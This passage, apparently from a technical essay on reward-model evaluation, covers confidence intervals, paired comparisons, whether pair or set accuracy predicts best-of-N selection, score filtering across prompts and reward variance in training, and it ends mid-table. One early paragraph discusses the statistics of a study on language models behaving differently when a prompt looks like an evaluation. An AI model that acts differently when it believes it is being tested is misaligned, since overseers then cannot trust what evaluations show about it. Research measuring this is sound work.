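Even this interval depends on an approximation that can fail with so little data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't use standard errors this way with fewer than a few hundred data points, because the resulting intervals are usually much too narrow. They recommend Bayesian methods or other frequentist methods instead. The approximation causes little error at 15 out of 30, but it would give a model with 28 out of 30 an interval of 84% to 102%, and accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 79% to 98% for the same score.

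The bootstrap has a similar problem. If a model picks the right answer in all 10 of the large tasks, every resample is also perfect and the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval in that case runs from 72% to 100%.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which tests whether language models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation, has a less extreme version of this problem. Its bootstrap resampled 20 items, keeping all 84 outputs for each item together. For one effect on harmful behaviour, the standard test gave a p-value of 0.025 (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect), while the bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper attributes the disagreement to a few resamples with almost no variation in harmful behaviour, which made their standard errors unstable, and relies on the smaller p-value. That choice is defensible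 because 99.5% of the resamples agreed on the direction of the effect, but I would still call the evidence weak because the 1,680 outputs came from only 20 items.

Larger benchmarks have some of the same uncertainty. The top model's 84.1% average on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about 1.1 points, if we treat each domain's score as a pass rate. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the two smallest domains, Ties and precise instruction following, which count as much in the average as the larger ones. The second-placed model in Malik and colleagues' results averages 82.1%, so the gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, if we ignore that both models answered the same prompts.

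### Comparing models on the same tasks

Two reward models that have scored the same tasks should be compared task by task. Both will tend to do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, and subtracting one result from the other removes this shared variation. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

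If two models each have 50% top-1 accuracy on the same 30 tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of 9.1 points. The standard error of the difference is 12.9 points if the models' results are treated as unrelated, but 9.1 if they have a correlation of 0.5. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation when the evaluator draws one set of tasks per resample and calculates both models' accuracies on it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, implements paired and clustered comparisons from a table with one row per item. Its methods are decades old, but few evaluation reports use them.

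For top-1 accuracy, only the tasks on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Suppose both models are right or both wrong on 19 of the 30 tasks, only A is right on 8, and only B is right on 3. A's accuracy is then 17 percentage points higher. But if the models were equally good, 11 disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 23% of the time.

A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 tasks and a standard error of 9.1 points, that is about 26 points. Detecting a 3-point difference in top-1 accuracy under the same assumptions would take about 2,200 tasks.

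Miller gets a lower figure, 969 questions for a 3-point difference, for an evaluation that gives partial credit. A small error makes this figure too high. Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 give 1/12. About 730 questions would therefore be enough, which is still far more than 30.

These intervals describe two particular trained models. Claiming that one training method is better than another also requires accounting for random variation between training runs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that models trained separately with the same configuration ranked 15% to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently. To compare methods, they therefore trained five models per method, each with a different random seed, and resampled both seeds and prompts.

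### More tasks or more candidates

A developer with a limited labelling budget can rank more candidates per task or add new tasks. For the earlier reward model, with 90% pair accuracy on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, the normal model implies that a standard error of 3 points in task-weighted accuracy requires 88 tasks with four candidates each (352 responses) or 59 tasks with eight (472 responses). Even with unlimited candidates per task, the developer would need at least 45 tasks, because ranking more answers to one prompt doesn't measure how the reward model does on other prompts.

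For effective accuracy, adding new tasks is usually the better choice, but this can differ for other quantities. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how to rank language models by their average usefulness when users and tasks differ. With only one comparison for each combination of user and task, we can learn how often one model wins but not by how much.

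A model can win most comparisons and still be less useful on average. Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 1, and one model is better by 0.1 on nine tasks out of ten and worse by 1 on the tenth. It is less useful by 0.01 on average. But if a gap of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning a comparison, the model wins 56% of the time overall. Adding more tasks with one comparison each would make the 56% estimate more precise without correcting the ranking. Aiyer and Shao prove that repeated comparisons within each context solve the problem, and that the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average usefulness that the ranking has to resolve.

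## Which number better predicts how well a reward model picks an answer?

Published evidence only weakly supports the idea that accuracy on ranked sets predicts best-of-N results better than accuracy on pairs does. An advantage for sets is expected because best-of-N chooses one response from a set. But the advantage is small when both accuracies are measured on similar responses, and the choice of test prompts and responses seems to matter more than whether the responses are grouped in pairs or sets.

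A study can settle which number predicts better only if it computes both on comparable data and checks each against the results of real selection. Most best-of-N studies test only one format, or test both on different data.

### Ten reward models, each in turn the true standard

Wen and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Their ten reward models, described earlier, all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and trained on about 105,000 preference pairs, with varying shares of the labels reversed. The researchers treated each model in turn as the true standard and tested the other nine against it. This gives 90 combinations of standard and tested model, but all of them come from the same ten models.

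For each combination, the researchers measured how much true quality the policy gained when it used the tested model instead of the standard. Let $J^*$ be the average reward according to the standard, $\pi_0$ the policy before any optimisation, $\pi$ the policy optimised with the tested model and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised with the standard itself. The measure is

$$\text{normalised drop ratio}=\frac{J^*(\pi)-J^*(\pi_0)}{J^*(\pi^*)-J^*(\pi_0)}.$$

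If the average reward starts at 0 and rises to 2.0 with the standard but 1.2 with the tested model, the ratio is 60%. The paper uses this ratio to measure "policy regret", a confusing name because a higher value is better. For best-of-N, the ratio is the same as recovery. The experiment used an N of 1,280, far more than most systems would draw.

The accuracy test used response pairs for 2,733 distinct prompts from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The policy then answered the same prompts. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with outcome using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two put the reward models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for policies trained with PPO.

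They also scored the reward model with the highest validation accuracy by how its outcome ranked, giving it 1 for the best outcome, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while picking one of the nine models at random would average 0.31. Choosing by validation accuracy is much better than guessing, but it often misses the best model. Some models with similar accuracies had quite different outcomes.

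The correlation of 0.753 partly reflects how different the ten models were. Reversing labels produces some very poor reward models, which almost any test can distinguish from good ones. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues made sets of reward models in two other ways, by varying the size of the underlying language model (from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and by varying how much of the training data each model saw. The correlation was much lower for the models that differed only in the amount of training data. The researchers suggest this may be because those models were so alike. A developer choosing between several decent reward models is also comparing similar models.

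We can't be confident that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results. The main PPO experiment had no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and its rank correlation was 0.61. A later experiment with the same reward models varied the penalty, and the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. The two no-penalty results should presumably have matched, but the difference of 0.13 is almost as large as the gap between best-of-N and PPO. It's still plausible that accuracy predicts best-of-N better, because best-of-N, unlike PPO, leaves the policy unchanged.

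### Five responses per prompt instead of two

Wen and colleagues then built new test sets with two or five responses per prompt. With five, they computed accuracy over all ten pairs and averaged it over prompts, which is effective accuracy as defined here. They also scored the same sets of five in other ways. The table shows how well each measure predicted the outcomes and how much that varied over 64 random draws of the test responses.

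| Measure | Responses per prompt | Rank correlation, best-of-N | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 2 | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Within-set pair accuracy | 5 | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall's tau | 5 | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Recovery when picking from the five | 5 | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, a newer rank correlation | 5 | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

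Increasing the number of responses from two to five raised the correlation for best-of-N by 0.021, a small gain for a test with ten times as many pairs.

We can judge the size of the gain by comparing the rows for Kendall's tau and pair accuracy, which should be identical. Without ties, tau is pair accuracy on a different scale, so both should rank the reward models in the same order. According to the paper, ties were rare, yet the two correlations differ by 0.009. Differences of about 0.01 between rows are therefore not meaningful, and the gain from adding responses is only about twice that.

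The larger sets probably helped mainly by reducing noise. If best-of-N needed a skill that pair accuracy misses, recovery on sets of five should have predicted it clearly better than pair accuracy on the same sets, but the difference was only 0.010. By the earlier formula for random scores, ten pairs from five responses hold as much information as six independent pairs, which should reduce random variation by a factor of √6, or 2.4. The variation in the table fell from 0.039 to 0.015, a factor of 2.6.

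Expected calibration error predicted best-of-N outcomes poorly, with a correlation of only 0.173. It measures whether the gaps between a reward model's scores imply the right probabilities. For example, pairs with a predicted 73% chance of being ranked correctly should be ranked correctly 73% of the time. A reward model can be overconfident about every pair and still pick the right answer, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

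### What happens at equal cost

Ranking five responses takes more work than comparing two, so a fairer comparison gives each test design the same amount of work. Wen and colleagues first held the total number of responses constant. Using more responses per prompt was generally more useful than using more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew, and the correlation eventually approached a ceiling. The pattern was similar when a different language model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, generated the responses for selection.

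They then held the number of human comparisons constant, using simulated annotators who made mistakes. Annotators picked the better of two responses 88% of the time when the true scores were 1 point apart, and 73% of the time when they were 0.5 apart. A sorting algorithm used these noisy choices to rank each set. For best-of-N, larger sets still helped, but when the number of comparisons was small, the benefit faded quickly as the sets grew. For PPO, larger sets had no significant benefit.

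This fits the earlier calculation of how many responses are needed for a given precision, which was 352 with sets of four and 472 with sets of eight. Pairs would need about 468 in the same example, so sets of four need fewer responses than pairs, but sets of eight do not.

### The choice of responses and prompts

The original RewardBench pairs predicted best-of-N better than any other measure in the table, including ranked sets of five, with a correlation of 0.753 against at most 0.677. For PPO, the ranked sets did better, with correlations of about 0.67 to 0.69 against 0.610 for the pairs. The two tests used the same language-model prompts but different responses, so something about the responses must matter more than how many there are.

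The language model that wrote the test responses doesn't alone determine how well accuracy on them predicts outcomes. Accuracy on test pairs from the policy itself had a correlation of 0.644 with best-of-N outcomes, while accuracy on pairs from three other language models had correlations between 0.680 and 0.703. For PPO, the policy's own responses had the highest correlation, at 0.648, compared with 0.527 to 0.603 for the other models, and the variation between draws was about 0.04. Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' responses can be far from accuracy on the policy's own. This is consistent with the correlations above, because a test can overstate every reward model's accuracy and still put the models in roughly the right order.

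The quality of the responses had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by the standard's scores, divided them into bands and built test pairs from different combinations. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N contained a response from the middle of the ranking and one from lower down. For PPO, they contained one from near the top and one from the middle.

The researchers explain this by saying that PPO changes the policy more aggressively and produces more responses that would rank near the top, so the reward model's accuracy on those responses matters more. That makes sense for PPO but is less convincing for best-of-N. The response picked from 1,280 usually scores at the far upper end of the reward model's range, so we would expect accuracy among good responses to matter a great deal. The finding may be specific to these ten models, whose errors all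 came from reversed labels.

Accuracy also predicts results better when the test prompts cover the same subject as the task, at least in some fields. Across the ten reward models, best-of-N results on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. For ordinary chat prompts, though, best-of-N results correlated more strongly with accuracy on a harder set of chat prompts (0.68) than with accuracy on the ordinary ones (0.53). With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on maths prompts was only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects how the policy answers the others.

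### RewardBench 2 and selection from 16 responses

In the best-of-16 test mentioned earlier, Malik and colleagues evaluated 113 reward models on real tasks instead of a synthetic standard. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and the seven evaluations covered maths, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general chat. They scored the reward models' picks using each evaluation's usual method.

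Across 113 models, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result of these picks. (Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line.) The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if we treat the models as independent, which they aren't, since many differ only in training settings. This is still the best evidence that a set-based benchmark can predict selection.

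Scores on the factuality questions had the strongest correlation of any domain, and maths scores predicted results on maths and coding particularly well. The Focus and Ties domains were less predictive. Malik and colleagues point out that the seven evaluations don't directly test those skills.

The researchers chose a fairly weak generator on purpose. They also tried three stronger language models, but those answered correctly more often, which left the reward models less to choose between. Results on the different evaluations then stopped correlating with each other. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when the 16 candidates vary a lot in quality. We should expect any benchmark to be less predictive when a strong policy answers questions it usually gets right.

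The experiment shows that accuracy on sets of four predicts selection from 16, but not that it does so better than pair accuracy, because it doesn't score the same data both ways. We can get a rough comparison from another part of the paper, which reports best-of-16 results for 17 reward models along with their scores on RewardBench 2 and several other benchmarks. These include RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and both parts of the benchmark by Frick and colleagues. One part has pairs labelled by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the other has the sets of 32 responses described earlier. The published scores give these Pearson correlations with the best-of-16 results:

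| Benchmark | Format | All 17 models | Without three deliberately bad models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, human preferences | Pairs | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Frick and colleagues, correctness | 32 responses per prompt | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly sets of four | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RewardBench | Pairs | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All five benchmarks appear to be excellent predictors if we include three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained on reversed labels. The worst of these gets 21.9% on RewardBench and 20.8% in best-of-16 selection, far below all the others. A single extreme point like this can produce a high correlation by itself. The last column is closer to the choice a developer faces.

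RewardBench 2, which uses sets of four, predicts selection better than RewardBench, which uses pairs. But two other pair benchmarks have higher correlations than RewardBench 2, so the format can't be the main reason. With 14 models, the differences are also uncertain. The 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.88 for RewardBench 2 and from about −0.13 to 0.78 for RewardBench. Removing one more reward model, the one with the lowest best-of-16 score of the 14, would lower the correlation to 0.49 for RewardBench 2 and 0.32 for RewardBench.

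Malik and colleagues would object that some rival benchmarks reuse prompts from well-known evaluations, which can make their predictions look better than they are. This criticism is fair for the correctness part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark, because that part includes questions from MATH and IFEval, two of the seven evaluations in the best-of-16 test. It doesn't apply in the same way to the human preference pairs, which have the highest correlation in the table.

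RMB offers a fairer comparison of formats because its pairs and lists come from the same collection of answers rated by GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues claim that the lists predict selection better than the pairs. They may be right, but each list contains two to five comparisons, so it also tests the reward model more thoroughly than a single pair does. A cleaner test would split every list into its winner-against-loser pairs and calculate pair accuracy on those. If the lists still predicted selection better, the extra information would have to come from how errors cluster within lists.

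Evidence from other datasets suggests that clustering doesn't differ much between ordinary reward models. On RMGAP, a model's pair accuracy almost determined its accuracy on sets of four, and when Le and colleagues compared models on UltraFeedback, the same model nearly always scored higher on both measures.

### A judge that looks better than it selects

Landesberg is often relevant to this question, but it tests language models acting as judges rather than trained reward models. It criticises a different number, the overall correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores across all prompts and answers. On the 5,000 best-of-four prompts described earlier, GPT-5 tied about 67% of the pairs and had a recovery of 21.0%. Its correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

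The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get good answers from every candidate and others get poor answers from all of them. A judge can earn a respectable correlation by noticing this, but it doesn't help to choose between four answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The remaining shares, 26% and 19%, come from differences within prompts. We can use them to calculate how much the within-prompt agreement adds to the overall correlation:

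$$\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\times0.27\approx0.06.$$

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 relates to choosing an answer. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts have better answers overall.

Landesberg shows the same point by recalibrating the scores of five judges. The adjustment stretches or compresses each judge's scale to match the reference scores without reversing the order of any two answers. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

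This is a good reason not to judge a selector by its overall correlation, but not a reason to reject validation accuracy, which only compares answers to the same prompt and so can't benefit from differences between prompts. Landesberg argues that pair labels can suffer from a similar problem, since agreement between judge and reference also splits into a part between prompts and a part within them. The part between prompts disappears if the order of the two answers in each pair is random, because both the judge and the reference then prefer the first answer half the time on every prompt. Easy pairs still raise the average.

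Pair accuracy would have been a decent guide here, as long as it counted ties. With ties counted as half, GPT-5's accuracy was 55.2%, which corresponds to a recovery of 16% in the normal model of scores and quality, not far from the actual 21.0%. On pairs without ties, its accuracy was 67.6%, which corresponds to a recovery of 53%, more than twice the actual recovery.

A smaller comparison of five judges on about 500 prompts shows what each correlation is good for:

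| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is within 6 points of recovery for every judge, as the normal model predicts. The overall correlation is too high for all five but ranks them in the right order, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to say which correlation ranks judges better, but a measure can be too high for every judge and still be highest for the best one.

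Easy candidates also inflate set-based measures. Each of the 5,000 prompts had a fifth answer from a model told to be unhelpful. With that answer included, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, its accuracy on pairs without ties from 67.6% to 88.2%, and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge's ability to choose among the other four answers hadn't changed. Measuring recovery on sets that contain obvious failures is therefore as misleading as measuring pair accuracy on easy pairs.

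In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-N, Landesberg had a single policy, Llama 3.3 70B, write four fresh answers to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be much higher, so the result is mainly a reason to test on the policy's own answers.

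### Comparing answers side by side

In Landesberg's audit of 7,000 matched pairs, described earlier, showing GPT-5 two answers at once removed most of its ties and raised recovery in best-of-two selection from 21.1% to 61.2%. The easy control pairs inflate these figures, but the improvement is large.

The results for four answers conflict. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg ranked the candidates by combining the available side-by-side judgements. Recovery was 51.3%, compared with 20.7% when the candidates were rated separately. But almost none of the prompts had judgements for all six pairs, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory.

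A stricter test collected all six judgements for every prompt, and side-by-side judging did worse:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, separate ratings | Recovery, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

It also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and GPT-5 scored 79.8% with separate ratings, far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, so the two tests must differ in some important way. Still, the results show that a large improvement at best-of-two may not carry over to best-of-four. A developer who wants to switch to side-by-side judging should test it with the number of candidates the system will use.

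Breaking ties by itself improved accuracy only slightly in a pilot with 500 prompts. Landesberg had the judge rate every answer five times and averaged the ratings. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy in picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Many of the tied answers must have differed in ways the judge couldn't reliably detect when it saw one answer at a time.

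### Predicting which answer suits a particular user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests pair accuracy where general quality doesn't decide the winner. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wants covered. For each question, a language model wrote a preferred answer that addresses these points and a rejected answer that avoids them. Human annotators rated both highly for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, however, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

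To see whether accuracy on these pairs predicts selection, the researchers had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, write 16 answers to each question. A reward model picked one, and a larger language model judged the pick against the user's list. The Spearman correlation between pair accuracy and selection results was 0.26, and for policies trained with PPO it was 0.37. An earlier personalised benchmark, in two versions, had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, so Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

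These correlations come from only six reward models. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. A correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking could produce the lead over the earlier benchmark in best-of-16 selection (0.26 against 0.09).

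Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by pointing out that each reward model's accuracy was measured on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The individual accuracies are therefore fairly precise, but the correlation still includes only six reward models. Their ranking also isn't fully settled, because four of the six have average accuracies between 65.9% and 68.5%.

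The low correlations therefore don't show whether pair accuracy predicts personalised selection. The benchmark has no ranked sets, so it can't be used to test whether they would predict it better. A simpler reason to expect weak results is that the reward models were given only the question and the answer, while the judge that scored their picks was also given information about what the user wanted.

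## What do the two numbers say about filtering data and training a policy?

Best-of-N only needs each prompt's scores to be in the right order. Filtering also needs scores to be comparable across prompts, and training depends on how far apart the scores are. Validation accuracy and effective accuracy don't measure either property, so a reward model could become much worse for filtering or training without either accuracy changing.

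### Filtering responses to two prompts

Suppose a developer has three essays about Rome and three Python functions, and wants to keep the best three as training data. The reward model ranks each group in the correct order. The last column shows its scores after we add 2 to each function's score.

| Response | True rating, 0 to 4 | Original score | Score with 2 added to functions |
|---|---|---|---|
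| Essay 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Essay 2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Essay 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Function 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Function 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Function 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

With the original scores, the filter keeps Essay 1, Essay 2 and Function 1, which have an average rating of 3.33. With the new scores, it keeps Function 1, Function 2 and Essay 1, and the average falls to 2.67. If we added 5 instead of 2, it would keep all three functions, and their average of 1.33 is lower than the 2.17 that three randomly picked responses would get on average. Pair accuracy, top-1 accuracy and exact-order accuracy are 100% with all three sets of scores.

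Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to measure this kind of selection. It puts the responses to all prompts into one pool, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and averages the human ratings of those responses. Their main pool has 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, so Poolwise keeps 454. One annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

Six public reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters selected responses with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33. Random selection would average 2.83, and sorting by the ratings themselves would reach 3.73. The reward models therefore achieved 41% to 56% of the possible gain over random selection.

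To see what limited the models' performance, the researchers kept each model's ranking of responses within every prompt and calculated the best number of responses to take from each prompt. That change alone would have closed about nine-tenths of the gap for all six models. Also correcting the rankings within prompts would have added only 0.035 to 0.055 points.

This calculation somewhat understates the importance of order within prompts, because an ideal filter can keep all four responses to a prompt when all are good, and their order then makes no difference. Some of the gap also comes from noise in the ratings, which no reward model could predict. Still, these models' main weakness as filters was in comparing responses across prompts, which neither accuracy number measures.

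### Teaching a reward model to compare prompts

A reward model can learn to compare prompts if it trains on ratings instead of preferences. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with ratings $h_j$ and scores $r_j$, and the averages are $\bar h$ and $\bar r$. The squared error between scores and ratings splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\frac1n\sum_j\big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

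The sum on the right depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The final term, the error in the prompt's average score, is the only part that changes when we add a constant to every score for that prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with three versions of the loss: the full loss, the loss without its final term, and the full loss with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. They used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They trained five models for each size and version of the loss, matching the starting weights and data order across versions, and tested every model on 1,123 new prompts.

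At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained without the average term had higher within-prompt accuracy than the models trained with the whole loss (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but they selected responses rated 0.118 points lower (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The smaller models showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 74.2% and 73.4% and a rating difference of 0.095 points. The whole loss gave the better selection in all five matched runs at both sizes, so a developer who chose by within-prompt accuracy would have picked the worse filter.

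The difference in accuracy is less than a point, and it doesn't mean that a reward model must get worse at ranking responses within a prompt to get better at comparing prompts. When the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the full loss gave higher accuracy than the loss without the average term (68.1% against 65.0%) and better selection. The model trained with the full loss selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by a model trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

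Correct averages helped more with filtering than with best-of-N selection. In the HelpSteer2 filtering experiment, models trained with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.078 points higher than those selected by models trained with shuffled averages. When the same models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the advantage was 0.021 points, and its interval included zero.

### Subtracting each prompt's average score

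Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine the per-prompt constants, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried removing them before filtering. For each HelpSteer prompt, they had two small language models write six reference responses each, then subtracted the average reward-model score of those 12 responses from the scores of the four candidates. The order of the candidates stayed the same for every prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model.

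Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop. Subtracting the averages replaced half of the responses it had selected. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the average rating of the selection fell by 0.50 × (3.31 − 2.65), or 0.33 points.

This model and two of the other five were trained on preference pairs, and subtraction made the selections of all three worse. Their constants must therefore carry useful information, even though the training loss doesn't constrain them. This is probably because a reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so what it learns about good and bad responses to one prompt also affects its scores for others. A prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this correlation comes from averaging over the same four responses, and it fell to between 0.22 and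 0.31 when the two averages came from different responses.

The result doesn't depend on human ratings alone. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions, subtracting the averages lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On a set of news summaries, it lowered the quality of the selected summaries for five of the six.

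The same raw-score threshold can still keep different shares of the responses in different datasets. Thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. A developer who wants to keep a fixed share of a new dataset should therefore set the threshold on that dataset.

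Filtering a whole pool can also change which prompts remain. A filter that works well keeps more responses to prompts with good candidates, and those may be the easier prompts. A developer who wants to cover every prompt can instead keep the best response to each, which is best-of-N.

A better selection doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered the same training data twice, once using raw scores and once using scores with the averages subtracted. Fewer than half of the selected responses were in both sets. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning.

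The researchers found no difference between the resulting policies. But each policy won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the model it started from, so the training had hardly any visible effect. The two judges also often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The test would therefore probably have missed a real difference between the policies.

### How score gaps affect training

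Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has a known ideal result. If training continued until the policy could gain nothing more, the relative probability of responses A and B would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B\mid x)}\;e^{\,[r(x,A)-r(x,B)]/\beta}.$$

A per-prompt constant cancels in policy training, so it doesn't cause the problem it causes in filtering. The size of the score gap matters, though. If β is 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the initial odds of A over B by 7.4, while a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.2. Both accuracies count either gap as one correct pair.

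Training usually stops well before this point, so the speed of improvement matters too. Razin and colleagues analyse it for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, RLOO and GRPO. The simplest case is a policy that stores one adjustable number for each possible response and gives a response a higher probability when its number is larger. If we leave out the penalty, each small training step changes the number for response $y$ in proportion to

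$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response and $\bar r$ is the average score of the policy's responses. A response gets a strong push only if the policy produces it fairly often and its score is well above or below average.

Here are two reward models that both order four responses perfectly:

| Response, best to worst | Probability | Wide scores | Push | Narrow scores | Push |
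|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.00 | +0.010 | 1.00 | +0.010 |
| B | 49% | 0.50 | +0.245 | 0.01 | +0.005 |
| C | 49% | −0.50 | −0.245 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| D | 1% | −1.00 | −0.010 | −1.00 | −0.010 |

The policy nearly always produces B or C, and their narrow scores are almost the same. The push towards B and away from C is therefore 50 times weaker than with the wide scores. Both sets of scores run from −1 to 1, so the difference isn't just one of units. The only large gaps in the narrow scores are between these two responses and ones that the policy almost never writes.

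Reward variance, the spread of the scores over the policy's own responses, captures this difference:

$$\text{reward variance}=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2.$$

It is 0.265 for the wide scores and 0.020 for the narrow ones. For this simple policy, the overall size of the gradient can't exceed the square root of the reward variance.

A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly as the policy changes. Razin and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when reward variance is low, because the quantities that control the gradient's growth are small too. Their result covers language models that generate text one token at a time, although it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The time needed to raise the average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

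$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times as long.

A less accurate reward model can sometimes train a policy faster than a more accurate one. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, and a reward model gives the best one a very high score but reverses the order of the other 99. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%. If the policy already produces the best response now and then, training will quickly make that response common. Top-1 accuracy is 100% both for this reward model and for the narrow scores in the table, so it doesn't show which would train the policy faster either.

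### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Razin and colleagues prove that this affects training, using two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first model's high-scoring response, but almost never the second's, learns quickly only from the first model. The reverse is true for a policy with the opposite tendencies.

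To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B with the five reward models described earlier, which had learned from different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and the policy's own. They made a sixth by moving the scores that defined the correct order closer together without changing that order. All the models' scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
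|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% |
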